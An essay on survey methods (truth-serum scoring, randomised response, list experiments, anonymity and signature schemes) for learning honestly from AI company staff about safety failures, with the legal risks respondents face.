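Prediction markets and scoring rules both need a known outcome to determine rewards. A question such as "Has your team shipped a model with a known safety problem?" may never have an outcome that outsiders can see. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on gathering expert judgement, lists three useful features of a method: it gives people a reason to be truthful, allows for some experts being better informed, and doesn't need the true answer. According to the paper, scoring rules, prediction markets and the Bayesian truth serum each have only some of these features.

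Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in the journal *Science* in 2004 to deal with the missing answer. Each respondent answers the question and also estimates what percentage of respondents will give each answer. The surveyor then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula:

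information score of an answer = log (actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* predictions. Suppose 30% of staff say yes and everyone predicted 15%. Using natural logarithms, everyone who said yes scores log (0.30 / 0.15) = log 2, or about 0.69, and everyone who said no scores log (0.70 / 0.85), or about −0.19.

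The full method scores the predictions too. For each possible answer, the surveyor multiplies the actual share by log (respondent's predicted share / actual share), then adds the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. Here everyone predicted 15%, so everyone's prediction score is about -0.07. The information scores average about +0.07, so the group's total score is zero.

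Weaver and Prelec use a question about cheating on taxes to explain why the surprisingly common answer should also be the honest one. People treat their own behaviour as evidence about everyone else's, so those who have exaggerated their deductions give higher estimates of how common this is than those who haven't. Both kinds of people also know this about each other. A cheat therefore expects the group's average prediction to be too low, because it includes the innocent people's low guesses, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common.

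The same reasoning applies to the safety question. Suppose employees whose team has shipped a known problem expect 30% of staff to say yes, and other employees expect 10%. The table gives the score each group can expect, treating its guess as the true share.

| Employee's true answer | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| No | −0.11 | 0.03 |

Each respondent does better by telling the truth, even though both expect "yes" to be the minority answer. A scheme that rewarded the most popular answer would push both to say no.

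### Which assumptions fail among AI staff

The proof of this result assumes that respondents have a common prior, meaning the same belief about how common each answer is before they take their own into account. Everyone who gives the same answer should then make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that people probably don't hold a belief uninformed by their own answer, and that the predictions of like-minded people vary a lot in practice.

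Among AI company staff, this premise would fail systematically because companies limit what teams tell each other. For example, a security manager who handles incident reports from the whole company may know that half the teams have shipped something with a known problem, though her own team has not. If she expects her colleagues to predict that 15% will answer "yes", an honest "no" would earn her log (0.50 / 0.85) = −0.53, and a false "yes" would earn log (0.50 / 0.15) = 1.20. She would therefore expect a higher truth serum score for lying, because she knows more than her colleagues. A surveyor can reduce the problem by asking about things that no respondent could know for the whole company, or by surveying people who know about equally much about it.

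Respondents also have to expect others to be honest. Suppose that 50 employees all deny having shipped a known problem, and each predicts that one in 50 will say yes. The version of the formula for limited numbers of respondents, which adds one to the count so that no share is ever zero, gives everyone a score of zero. An employee who truthfully said yes would also score zero, so she gains nothing by admitting it. Colleagues who talk to one another and all have some reason to protect the company could settle into this pattern without agreeing to it.

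Most respondents can't check the scoring formula, so they have to trust that honest answers will earn them more. Weaver and Prelec found that people can learn this from experience. Participants who were paid by the formula without having it explained answered more honestly as the survey went on. AI researchers are better able than most to look up the proof, but they would also see the assumptions it depends on.

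The formula also needs many respondents, and how many depends on beliefs the surveyor can't see. In an example from Witkowski and Parkes, there is a 70% chance that 80% of people would truthfully answer yes, and a 30% chance that only 10% would. Someone whose true answer is yes thinks there is a 76% chance that another respondent will say yes. With a very large group, she earns 0.19 by answering honestly and −0.24 by lying. With three people, she earns −0.45 by answering honestly and +0.30 by lying. The poll of METR staff had 10 to 12 respondents per question, which may have been too few for the original formula to work.

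### A version for three or more people

Witkowski and Parkes repaired the method for small groups. Their version works for any group of at least three people, but only for questions with two possible answers. Respondents still give an answer and a prediction. To score one employee, call her Ana, the surveyor picks two colleagues, Ben and Carl, and works in three steps:

1. Take Ben's prediction of the share who will say yes. Raise it if Ana said yes and lower it if she said no. The size of the shift is the distance from Ben's prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer.
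2. Treat the shifted number as a forecast of whether Carl said yes, and score it with the quadratic rule.
3. Score Ana's own prediction against Carl's answer in the same way, and add the two scores.

Suppose Ben said no and predicted 34%, and Carl said yes. If Ana says yes, the surveyor raises Ben's 34% to 68%, and she scores 0.90 because Carl said yes. If she says no, the surveyor lowers it to zero, and she scores zero. Ana doesn't know Ben's or Carl's answers in advance, but if her true answer is yes, she expects to score 0.79 on average by saying so and 0.66 by lying.

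The method works because Ana's experience is evidence that Ben didn't have when he made his prediction. If she could see the prediction, she would move it towards her own answer. The quadratic rule always pays more for a forecast closer to what the forecaster believes, so she wants the surveyor to move it that way too. The logarithmic rule is also proper but doesn't have this property. The total score is always between 0 and 2, so no respondent owes money.

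The repair still relies on a common prior, so the security manager could still gain from lying. It also lets Ana work out Carl's answer if the surveyor shows her the part of her score for her own prediction, because that part depends only on her prediction and his answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can also help an outsider decide which answer to believe. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted, even if most of them gave a different one.

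Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, so they say no and expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of yes answers is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is also the correct one. Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much, since those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, because two questions with opposite answers can produce the same votes and confidence.

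They tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classed as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they had also asked about confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. The reduction in errors was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted close votes and the rule had less chance to overturn the majority.

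The art results are the most relevant to AI companies. Expensive works are rare, so even professionals hesitate to call one expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of classing a $100,000 piece as worth more than $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Employees judging whether their company has a serious safety problem may hesitate in the same way, since most of them will know that most alarms turn out to be false.

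The rule also suits secrets that only one team knows, since staff don't have to describe them. Suppose all staff say whether, given what they know, the next model's safety tests will more likely than not go badly. The 20% who work near the tests say yes and guess that 25% of staff will say yes. The other 80% say no and guess that 5% will say yes. The rule picks "yes", despite the majority saying no, because the actual share of yes answers (20%) is higher than the average prediction (9%).

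Picking the answer that proves more popular than respondents predicted works only for a question with one right answer for everybody. "Has your team shipped a model with a known safety problem?" has a different right answer for each team, so a surprisingly high number of yeses shows only that staff underestimated how many colleagues would say yes. The rule is also easy to manipulate. If 20 of 100 respondents say yes and the average prediction is 22%, the verdict is no. If ten people then change their prediction from 22% to 0%, the average falls to 19.8% and the verdict becomes yes. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage this.

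Respondents who were asked about state capitals or paintings also had no reason to hide what they thought. A single staff survey could not show that the rule was working, either. In simulations with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the rule's advantage over a majority vote reached statistical significance only 40% of the time.

### The survey of psychologists

The use of the truth serum most similar to a survey of AI staff is probably a study that Prelec published with Leslie John and George Loewenstein in 2012. They asked academic psychologists at major US universities about questionable research practices, such as reporting only the studies that worked. The respondents were insiders describing conduct that could harm their own reputation and their profession's.

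The researchers emailed 5,964 psychologists, and 2,155 (36%) responded. For each of ten practices, respondents said whether they had ever done it, what percentage of other psychologists had, and what percentage of those would admit it. The researchers told one group that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice and that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation. They didn't explain the formula but linked to Prelec's article in *Science*. They told the control group only that they would make a donation for each respondent. Donating to charity instead of paying respondents let the survey stay anonymous.

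| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report all measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Failing to report all conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive tended to raise admissions most for the practices that respondents considered hardest to defend, which is where you would expect the most lying. But after allowing for the number of comparisons, only two of the ten differences were clearly larger than chance, those for stopping data collection early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted. The tripling for falsified data is based on very few people and could be luck, and the pattern was weaker without that item.

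The design can't show whether the formula itself had any effect, because the truth serum group was both told that honesty would be rewarded and actually rewarded for it. Respondents who never saw the scoring rule can't have worked out their best answer under it. They may have disliked costing a charity money by lying. If so, that would help anyone surveying AI staff, because appealing to that reluctance doesn't require a common prior or a large sample.

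The researchers also used the two questions about other people to estimate the true rate. If 30% admit something, and respondents think half of those who did it would admit it, the true figure should be about 60%. By averaging three such estimates, they estimated that 9% of psychologists had falsified data, compared with the 1.7% who admitted it. Asking AI staff how many colleagues would admit a problem they knew about could allow a similar correction, if staff can judge this.

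A smaller survey of 133 people at a conference compared answer formats. People who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to an average of 6.0 of 25 practices, while people who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8. Someone who did something once may feel that "no" is closer to the truth than "yes". Changing the answer options costs nothing, and the effect looks larger than that of the truth serum.

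### What the questions measured

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that the psychologists' answers were less damning than they looked. A careful researcher who runs many extra checks can't publish them all, so would have to answer yes when asked about failing to report all measures. Respondents also had no good way to explain an innocent yes, and people trying to be cooperative dislike answering "no" ten times in a row.

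Fiedler and Schwarz also object that the share of people who have ever done something doesn't show how often they do it, just as the number of people who have ever entered a church doesn't measure church attendance. They surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Society with more specific wording and also asked how often each practice had occurred. Of these, 47% admitted that they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected only about 10% of published findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who admitted a practice was about five times the share of findings affected.

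Part of this dispute is over the word "prevalence", because the American researchers had asked how many people did these things, not how often. The German study changed both the country and the wording, so it can't show which one lowered the admission rates. But its criticism of the wording also applies to surveys of AI company staff. Developers list known safety problems in the system cards of the models they release, so an honest employee would have to say yes to "Has your team shipped a model with a known safety problem?" Truth serum payments would make answers to that question more honest but no more informative. A better question would ask how many times the team has released a model with a problem that the respondent thought should have delayed the release.

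Fiedler and Schwarz also report a finding that is a problem for the truth serum itself. They asked 35 Dutch graduate students to estimate what percentage of hypothesis tests involved each practice. Those estimates should have been far lower than the percentage of researchers who had ever used the practice, but they nearly matched the rates at which American researchers admitted to it. The students were probably reporting how familiar each practice sounded. If AI staff guess at their colleagues' answers in the same way, their predictions contain little of the knowledge that the method relies on.

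### Payment and company shares

It is unclear whether any survey of AI company staff has used truth-serum scoring. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects on artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. The page covers only the lab's own work, so someone else may have tried the method at an AI company.

Many AI company employees would also have a financial reason to give reassuring answers, since they own shares in the company. The nearest evidence on competing payments comes from Weaver and Prelec, who showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. Without the truth serum, paying participants an extra 10 cents for every item they claimed to know made them claim more items. Participants who could win $25 for a truth-serum score in the top third claimed fewer of the invented items than the control group,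 even when they also earned 10 cents per claim.

The stakes in that experiment favoured honesty, since claiming all 24 invented items would have earned $2.40, while the chance of a $25 prize was worth about $8 on average. An employee's shares could be worth far more than any survey prize, but her own answer barely affects their value. If she owns $1 million in shares and one extra "yes" in the published results would lower the price by a thousandth of a percent, answering "yes" honestly would cost her $10. In the three-person example, lying lowered a person's score by about 6% of the maximum, so a maximum payment of about $160 would be enough to outweigh the $10.

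Overcoming an employee's fear of being identified would take much larger payments than offsetting an honest answer's effect on the share price. If she sees a 1% chance that someone will trace the answer to her, and she would then lose $500,000 in shares she hasn't yet received, honesty costs her $5,000 on average. The maximum payment for a single question would have to be about $80,000. If the chance of tracing fell to one in 100,000, honesty would cost her $5 on average, and a maximum of about $80 would be enough. These amounts are invented, but payment could plausibly outweigh the effect on the share price, though not a real risk of losing the job.

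Paying staff individually also makes it easier to trace answers to them, because someone has to know how much each person's answers earned. Donating the money to charity avoids the payment record, as it did for the psychologists, but then the employee weighs a risk to her own income against a benefit to someone else.

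## Anonymity, confidentiality and deniable answers

No plausible payment makes up for a real risk of losing a job, so a surveyor has to make exposure less likely or less harmful. Under anonymity, nobody, including the surveyor, can link an answer to a person. Under confidentiality, the surveyor could make the link but promises not to reveal it. Deniability still protects respondents after someone has traced an answer to them, because the recorded answer doesn't prove what they believe or did.

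At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The account comes from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns, so he isn't neutral. But if Balesni is right, an employee might get into trouble for taking part in an outside survey, whatever she wrote in it.

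The employer is the most obvious threat to a respondent, but a court can also order the surveyor to hand over records, someone can steal or leak them, and the surveyor can misuse them.

| Threat | Anonymity | Confidentiality | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer tries to find out who said what | Protects, unless details in the answers point to one person | Protects while the surveyor keeps the promise | Hides the true answer, but not the fact of taking part |
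| Court orders the surveyor to hand over records | Surveyor has no names to hand over | Surveyor may have to break the promise | Records contain only weak evidence about each person |
| Someone leaks or steals the records | Thief gets answers without names | Thief gets both | Thief gets names and weak evidence |
| Surveyor misuses the answers | Protects | No protection | Protects |

Confidentiality is usually the worst of the three for respondents, but surveyors still choose it because it lets them confirm that respondents work where they say they do, score a person's forecasts over several years and ask what an odd answer meant. Anthropic, for example, followed up with identified respondents in one of its own staff surveys. How far respondents can rely on a promise of confidentiality depends on the interests of whoever holds their names. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* makes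 this point about OpenAI's whistleblowing channels, which run through the legal team that would also defend the company against the complaint.

### Anonymous signatures on a letter

The best sign that AI company staff want protection comes from a letter rather than a survey. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list saved on July 28 by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 (23.5%) anonymous.

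Signing the petition carried little obvious risk. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed, and that Anthropic publicly backed it. Nearly a quarter of the signatories nevertheless withheld their names. They may have had reasons other than fear of their employer, such as online harassment, their immigration status or a general dislike of public petitions. Still, a survey about safety failures at a named company asks for far more sensitive information, so its organisers should expect a larger share of staff to want protection.

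The list gives just an employer for each anonymous signatory. Meta had only 62 signatories, named and anonymous combined, but an anonymous one could be almost anyone who works there. Many named signatories also gave a job title and sometimes a team, which would have made an anonymous signatory much easier to identify. The saved copy poses another risk, because anyone who signed by name and later switched to anonymous would still be named in it.

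The organisers of an open letter may know who its anonymous signers are. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organisers of a February 2026 letter about limits on military AI told signers that they could stay anonymous, but also that signatures were verified. If the organisers checked each signature against a work account or a document, they knew who the anonymous signers were, so those signers had confidentiality rather than anonymity.

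Venezuela is the standard example of the danger of such lists. IPTF's *Resilient civic participation*, which proposes a petition system for the Ethereum blockchain, describes the 2004 petition for a recall vote against President Hugo Chávez, which collected 2.4 million signatures. A member of the National Assembly put the signers' names and national ID numbers on his website, and public-sector employers fired workers on the list. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Venezuela responsible for the dismissals in 2018, fourteen years after the petition and too late to be much of a deterrent. IPTF concludes that a petition system should keep only a count and never produce a list.

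### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

AIWI developed its survey of AI company staff with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extended part takes ten. The questions cover which concerns staff think people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and what channels exist. They are more about the conditions for raising a concern than about the concerns themselves, which in itself makes them less dangerous to answer.

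Respondents go through the survey in the following steps:

1. Someone on a personal device and a private network can start straight away. Anyone on a work device or an insecure network scans a code and switches to another device.
2. The survey runs on LimeSurvey, a survey tool, and AIWI says that it doesn't track internet addresses or use cookies.
3. Respondents can skip every question, including the one about which company they work for.
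4. Those who want to talk further can leave contact details, which AIWI stores separately from the answers, or book an encrypted video call. AIWI suggests using an email alias for the booking.

The first step guards against monitoring by the employer, which can see much of what happens on its own laptops and networks. It works only if the respondent switches devices early enough. An employee who opens the invitation on a work laptop and then scans the code has already left a record of her visit to a whistleblowing organisation's website.

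If AIWI doesn't log internet addresses, there is no record of them for a leak or court order to expose. But respondents can't check the setting, so they have to trust AIWI. AIWI also runs a contact form over Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and respondents who reached the survey the same way wouldn't need to trust AIWI about addresses. The encryption that AIWI mentions stops others from reading answers on their way to the server, but it doesn't protect them from people who can read them once they arrive.

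Storing contact details separately helps if someone steals only one of the two files. If both files record the time of each entry, anyone who has both could match them up, so the surveyor should delete the times or round them to the week. Apple's alias service hides the sender by creating a random address. For Google accounts, AIWI suggests adding "+survey" to the username, but that only helps to sort incoming mail, since the person's ordinary address still appears before the plus sign.

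AIWI also tells respondents that it won't compare or rank companies, so making an employer look good or bad achieves nothing. This is a sensible way to discourage answers slanted either way, but it deprives outsiders of the comparison they would probably most like to see.

AIWI says it will publish a report, but doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Some findings are public from what seems to be a separate, earlier AIWI survey of staff at frontier AI developers. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and roughly half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. If a survey asks staff to report problems, some would therefore leave out things they had seen because they weren't sure those things counted.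 Outside its surveys, AIWI has published 6 cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies.

### Proving employment without giving a name

A survey that anyone can fill in may describe people who don't work at the companies in question. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. As reasons for silence, 42% chose fear of blacklisting and 40% chose fear of losing equity. These figures would be important if the respondents build frontier models, but "AI worker" is a loose label that people can easily claim, so the poll is weak evidence about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic unless somebody checked where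 the respondents work.

The simplest way to check that respondents work at the company is to send the survey to their work email addresses. But this reveals each respondent's identity to the surveyor and sends the invitation through the employer's mail server. AIWI uses four less intrusive checks, each of which sacrifices some privacy or accuracy.

AIWI recruits survey respondents through particular routes and uses the route as a first indication of who is answering. If it gives one employee a link to pass on to trusted colleagues, answers through that link probably come from real staff. They also come from a small group, and a smaller group makes this check more reliable but the answers less anonymous.

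The initiative also monitors metadata about how people complete the survey and looks for inconsistent navigation, yet it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. Perhaps it means that it collects no identifying metadata, but a cautious engineer would notice the contradiction and might decide not to take the survey.

The third check is trivia questions about details that only someone inside these organisations would know. They would filter out most pranksters, but not former employees or a company's own security staff who wanted to see the questions. They also undermine the promise that nobody has to name their employer, because a correct answer about one company's internal structure reveals the respondent's employer.

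AIWI removes responses that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith. This could exclude honest employees whose answers conflict because they blurred their seniority or start date to protect themselves.

Cryptographers have better tools for this, of which the easiest to picture is the blind signature. It works like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper:

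1. The employee's computer picks a long random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. She sends the disguised number to a verifier, together with proof that she works at the company.
3. The verifier checks the proof and signs the disguised number without learning what it is.
4. Her computer removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid for the original number.
5. Some days later, she submits the survey from home with the number and its signature. The surveyor accepts each number once and can't tell which employee it belongs to.

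This separates the person from the answers even if the verifier and the surveyor are the same organisation. But the verifier still knows who asked for a signature, and so roughly who took part. If only five people ask, it knows that any responses came from those five. It could delete its records. It could also give signatures to everyone on a staff list, so that having one doesn't show who took part, but outsiders rarely have such a list.

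A ring signature avoids the verifier. The signer combines her own secret key with the public keys of, say, 200 colleagues, and the result proves that one of the 201 signed without showing which. She needs nobody's permission, not even that of the colleagues she puts under suspicion. A group signature requires members to join, and in the usual versions a manager can later reveal who signed, so it provides confidentiality rather than anonymity. The basic ring signature doesn't stop one person from answering more than once, though some variants do. The system that IPTF proposes has a similar aim. Signers prove that they are eligible and can sign at most once, and no list remains.

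All of these methods require considerable effort from respondents. Staff at AI companies are better able to follow the instructions than most people, but a tool that takes half an hour to set up would mostly attract people who already have something they badly want to say. Signature schemes also can't protect a respondent whose answers reveal who she is.

### How a few harmless questions identify someone

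Suppose a company has 1,500 technical staff and a survey asks for their team (10 options), seniority (4 levels) and time at the company (3 bands). The answers sort people into 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 cells. That averages 12.5 people per cell, but staff may be spread unevenly, so some cells could hold few enough people to identify them.

Staff are not spread evenly across levels and tenure. Suppose that half are at the lowest level, 30% at the second, 15% at the third and 5% at the top, and that 40% have been there for less than a year, 45% for one to three years and 15% for longer. If every team has the same mix, a team of 150 has about one person at the top level with more than three years' service. In a team of 40, five of the twelve combinations of level and tenure have fewer than two people on average. Safety teams tend to be small, and outsiders want their answers most.

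Each further question divides the cells again. Asking which of three offices someone works in would make 360 cells with about 4 people each. An employer can match the answers to its personnel records in minutes. An outsider would find this harder but could match some answers using professional networking sites or public lists, such as the named signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*.

A surveyor can publish the results by team and by seniority but never by both together, and withhold results for any group smaller than ten. This doesn't help if someone gets hold of the raw data, which lists each person's team and seniority next to their answer about safety. The published tables can also reveal individual answers. If 11 of the 40 people in a team report a hidden safety problem, and 9 of the 38 who aren't managers do, then both managers reported one. A large group doesn't protect its members if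 they all give the same answer, since the employer then knows what each of them said.

The safest course is not to ask for identifying details. A survey that needs to compare safety staff with everybody else could include one question with two options, which would leave hundreds of people in one group and perhaps a hundred in the other. Written comments can also identify people. If an employee describes an incident at which six people were present, she narrows the possible authors from 1,500 to six, and her employer can compare the comment's style with years of her messages.

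### Randomised response

The surveyor can also design the survey so that an answer is nearly useless as evidence against the respondent, even if someone traces it. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a way to do this called randomised response.

Each employee privately flips two coins. Unless both land heads, she answers "true" or "false" to the statement "My team has released a model with a problem that I thought should have delayed the release." If both land heads, she answers "true" or "false" to the opposite statement, "My team has never released such a model." The surveyor sees only her answer and never learns which statement it refers to.

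Call the chance of the direct statement *p* (0.75 with two coins) and the true share of employees who have had the experience *π*. Some "true" answers come from people who have had it and answered the direct statement, and others from people who haven't had it and answered the opposite:

share answering "true" = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives the estimator:

estimated *π* = (share answering "true" − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

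Suppose that 20 of 100 employees have had the experience. About 15 of them get the direct statement and answer "true". Of the other 80, about 20 get the opposite statement and also answer "true". The surveyor counts 35 "true" answers and calculates (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20, which matches the actual share, without knowing whether any particular employee has had the experience.

But the coins add noise. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is √(*λ*(1 − *λ*) / *n*) / (2*p* − 1), where *λ* is the share answering "true" and *n* is the number of respondents. For 100 people this is about 0.095, against 0.04 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Surveyors would need nearly 570 people to match the precision that a direct question gets from 100.

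The table varies the chance of the direct statement and holds the true share at 20%. The last column gives the chance that an employee has had the experience if someone traces a "true" answer to her.

| Chance of the direct statement | Standard error, 100 people | Standard error, 16 people | Chance that a traced "true" means yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct question) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.055 | 0.14 | 69% |
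| 75% | 0.095 | 0.24 | 43% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.62 | 27% |

With two coins, a "true" traced to an employee is 3 to 1 evidence that she has had the experience, which would raise a manager's suspicion from 20% to 43%. That would prove little in a formal process, but it may be enough for a manager who is only deciding whom to leave off a sensitive project. The protection also weakens when the survey is repeated. If the employee flips new coins in three yearly surveys and says "true" to the same statement each time, the combined evidence is 27 to 1, which raises the same 20% suspicion to 87%.

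In a survey of 16 people, randomised response is close to useless. An estimate of 20% with a standard error of 0.24 is compatible with anything from nobody to two thirds of the group. Whether it is worth using in a larger group depends on how many people would lie to a direct question. If half of those who have had the experience would deny it, the direct question gives about 10% instead of 20%, however many people answer. Among 100 employees, the typical total error is then about 0.10 for both methods, so randomised response gains almost nothing. Among 400, the error is still 0.10 for the direct question but 0.05 for randomised response. Among 16, the direct question is clearly better (0.12 against 0.24) even though half the relevant people are lying. A surveyor who can reach only a dozen or two employees should therefore put the effort into real anonymity.

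Respondents should flip their own coins. If the survey's website picked the statement, the surveyor could record which one it showed, and deniability would again depend on trusting the surveyor.

### List experiments

List experiments hide each person's sensitive answer in a total. The surveyor splits respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements and reports how many are true, without saying which. The other does the same with a fifth, sensitive statement added, such as "I have seen a safety test result that my company chose not to publish." If the first group averages 2.1 true statements and the second 2.3, the difference suggests that about 20% of staff have seen such a result.

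Respondents don't have to flip coins or trust a formula, and they can easily see why their answer is safe. The method is even noisier than randomised response, though. If each harmless statement is true of half the staff, independently of the others, the standard error is about 0.21 with 100 respondents and about 0.52 with 16. Surveyors can reduce the noise by choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that most people's totals are close to 2.

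A respondent who answers 5 out of 5 loses the protection, because all the statements must then be true of them. If the four other statements are independent and each is true of half the staff, one in sixteen of those who have seen an unpublished result would have to either reveal that they have or lie. Using statements that are rarely true of the same person helps here too.

At an AI company, the harmless statements also need to be things the employer doesn't know. Personnel records show whether statements like "I have worked here for more than two years" and "I work in the London office" are true of a respondent, so a manager who obtained the answers could subtract the true ones from that person's total. Statements about hobbies or siblings are safer.

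*Sensitive Questions* (Imai 2015) lists another indirect technique, the endorsement experiment. Respondents rate a proposal, and a random half are told that a particular person or group supports it. The difference in ratings between the two halves shows what respondents think of the supporter. A surveyor could measure how much staff trust their company's leaders on safety by telling half of them that the leaders support a proposal. The technique measures attitudes, so it wouldn't reveal how many staff have seen a particular failure.

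### Tests against a known answer

These techniques usually produce higher rates of admission than direct questions, and researchers often assume the higher figure is more accurate. Testing that assumption requires a case in which the truth is on record. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) used Mississippi's 2011 vote on an anti-abortion measure. They asked people how they had voted, both directly and with the three indirect techniques, and compared the estimates with the official result.

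Direct questions understated the vote against the measure. The indirect techniques came closer to the official result, and endorsement experiments and randomised response had the least bias, according to PoliSciData's summary. This is good evidence that people hide things when asked directly and that indirect techniques reveal some of what they hide. The finding transfers imperfectly to AI staff, because voters presumably feared nothing worse than an awkward moment with an interviewer, and nobody was going to check their answers against a personnel file. The official result is also only a total, so if some people wrongly admitted to a vote and others wrongly denied it, the errors would partly cancel out and make the technique look more accurate than it was.

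Deniable answer formats can produce false admissions. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested for them in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (2017) by asking about things that almost nobody has experienced, such as receiving a donated organ. They used the crosswise model, a relative of Warner's method in which respondents see a sensitive and a harmless question together and say only whether their two answers are the same. The results showed a noticeable share of apparent organ recipients. Greater candor can't explain this. More likely, some respondents misread the instructions or clicked at random.

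Even a few careless respondents can inflate these estimates. Suppose that 2% of staff have seen a serious incident hidden, and that 10% of respondents ignore the coins and pick "true" or "false" at random. Warner's estimator then gives 6.8%, more than three times the real figure. List experiments have the same weakness, because people who pick a number at random pick higher ones on average from a longer list. If 10% do so, their answers add 0.05 to the difference between the average counts for the four-statement and five-statement lists, which raises the estimated rate by five percentage points. These errors hardly matter when the true rate is 40%, but they can make up most of the result for rare and serious events, which outsiders most want to hear about.

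Another version of randomised response errs in the opposite direction. Respondents flip a coin, say "yes" if it lands tails whatever the truth, and answer honestly if it lands heads. An employee with nothing to admit may not want to accuse her own company because of a coin flip. If one in ten of those told to say "yes" refuses, and the true rate is again 2%, the estimate comes out at −8%. The surveyor would know that a negative figure was wrong, but with a true rate of 20%, the same refusals would produce a believable 10%.

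Surveyors can measure part of the problem by copying the organ question. They could include a statement that is false for everyone, such as having worked at an office the company has never had. If the technique counted 5% of respondents as admitting to that, a 7% rate of hidden incidents would be mostly error. But the check needs hundreds of respondents, as the real question does, and few companies have enough technical staff willing to answer both.

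## What staff may lawfully disclose

Anonymity makes an employer less likely to trace a survey answer to an employee. If the employer does trace an answer, its legal options depend on the contracts the employee has signed and on whether a whistleblower law covers both what she said and whom she told.

### What binds a respondent

AI company staff normally sign confidentiality agreements, promising not to reveal non-public information they learn at work. Some have also signed non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company and can forbid even true statements or opinions based entirely on public information. This matters for expectation questions, because a forecast that the company's next model will do badly in its safety tests might disparage the company without revealing any facts.

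Trade-secret law applies to staff regardless of what they have signed. In the US, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company can sue over a leak, and deliberate theft can be a crime. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an employee who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover telling a researcher. The researcher can be liable too, because persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy counts as an improper way to acquire a secret.

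An employer can also punish a respondent without suing. Transformer notes that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so it can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative payouts. Staff who leave normally forfeit their unvested equity, the shares they would have earned by staying.

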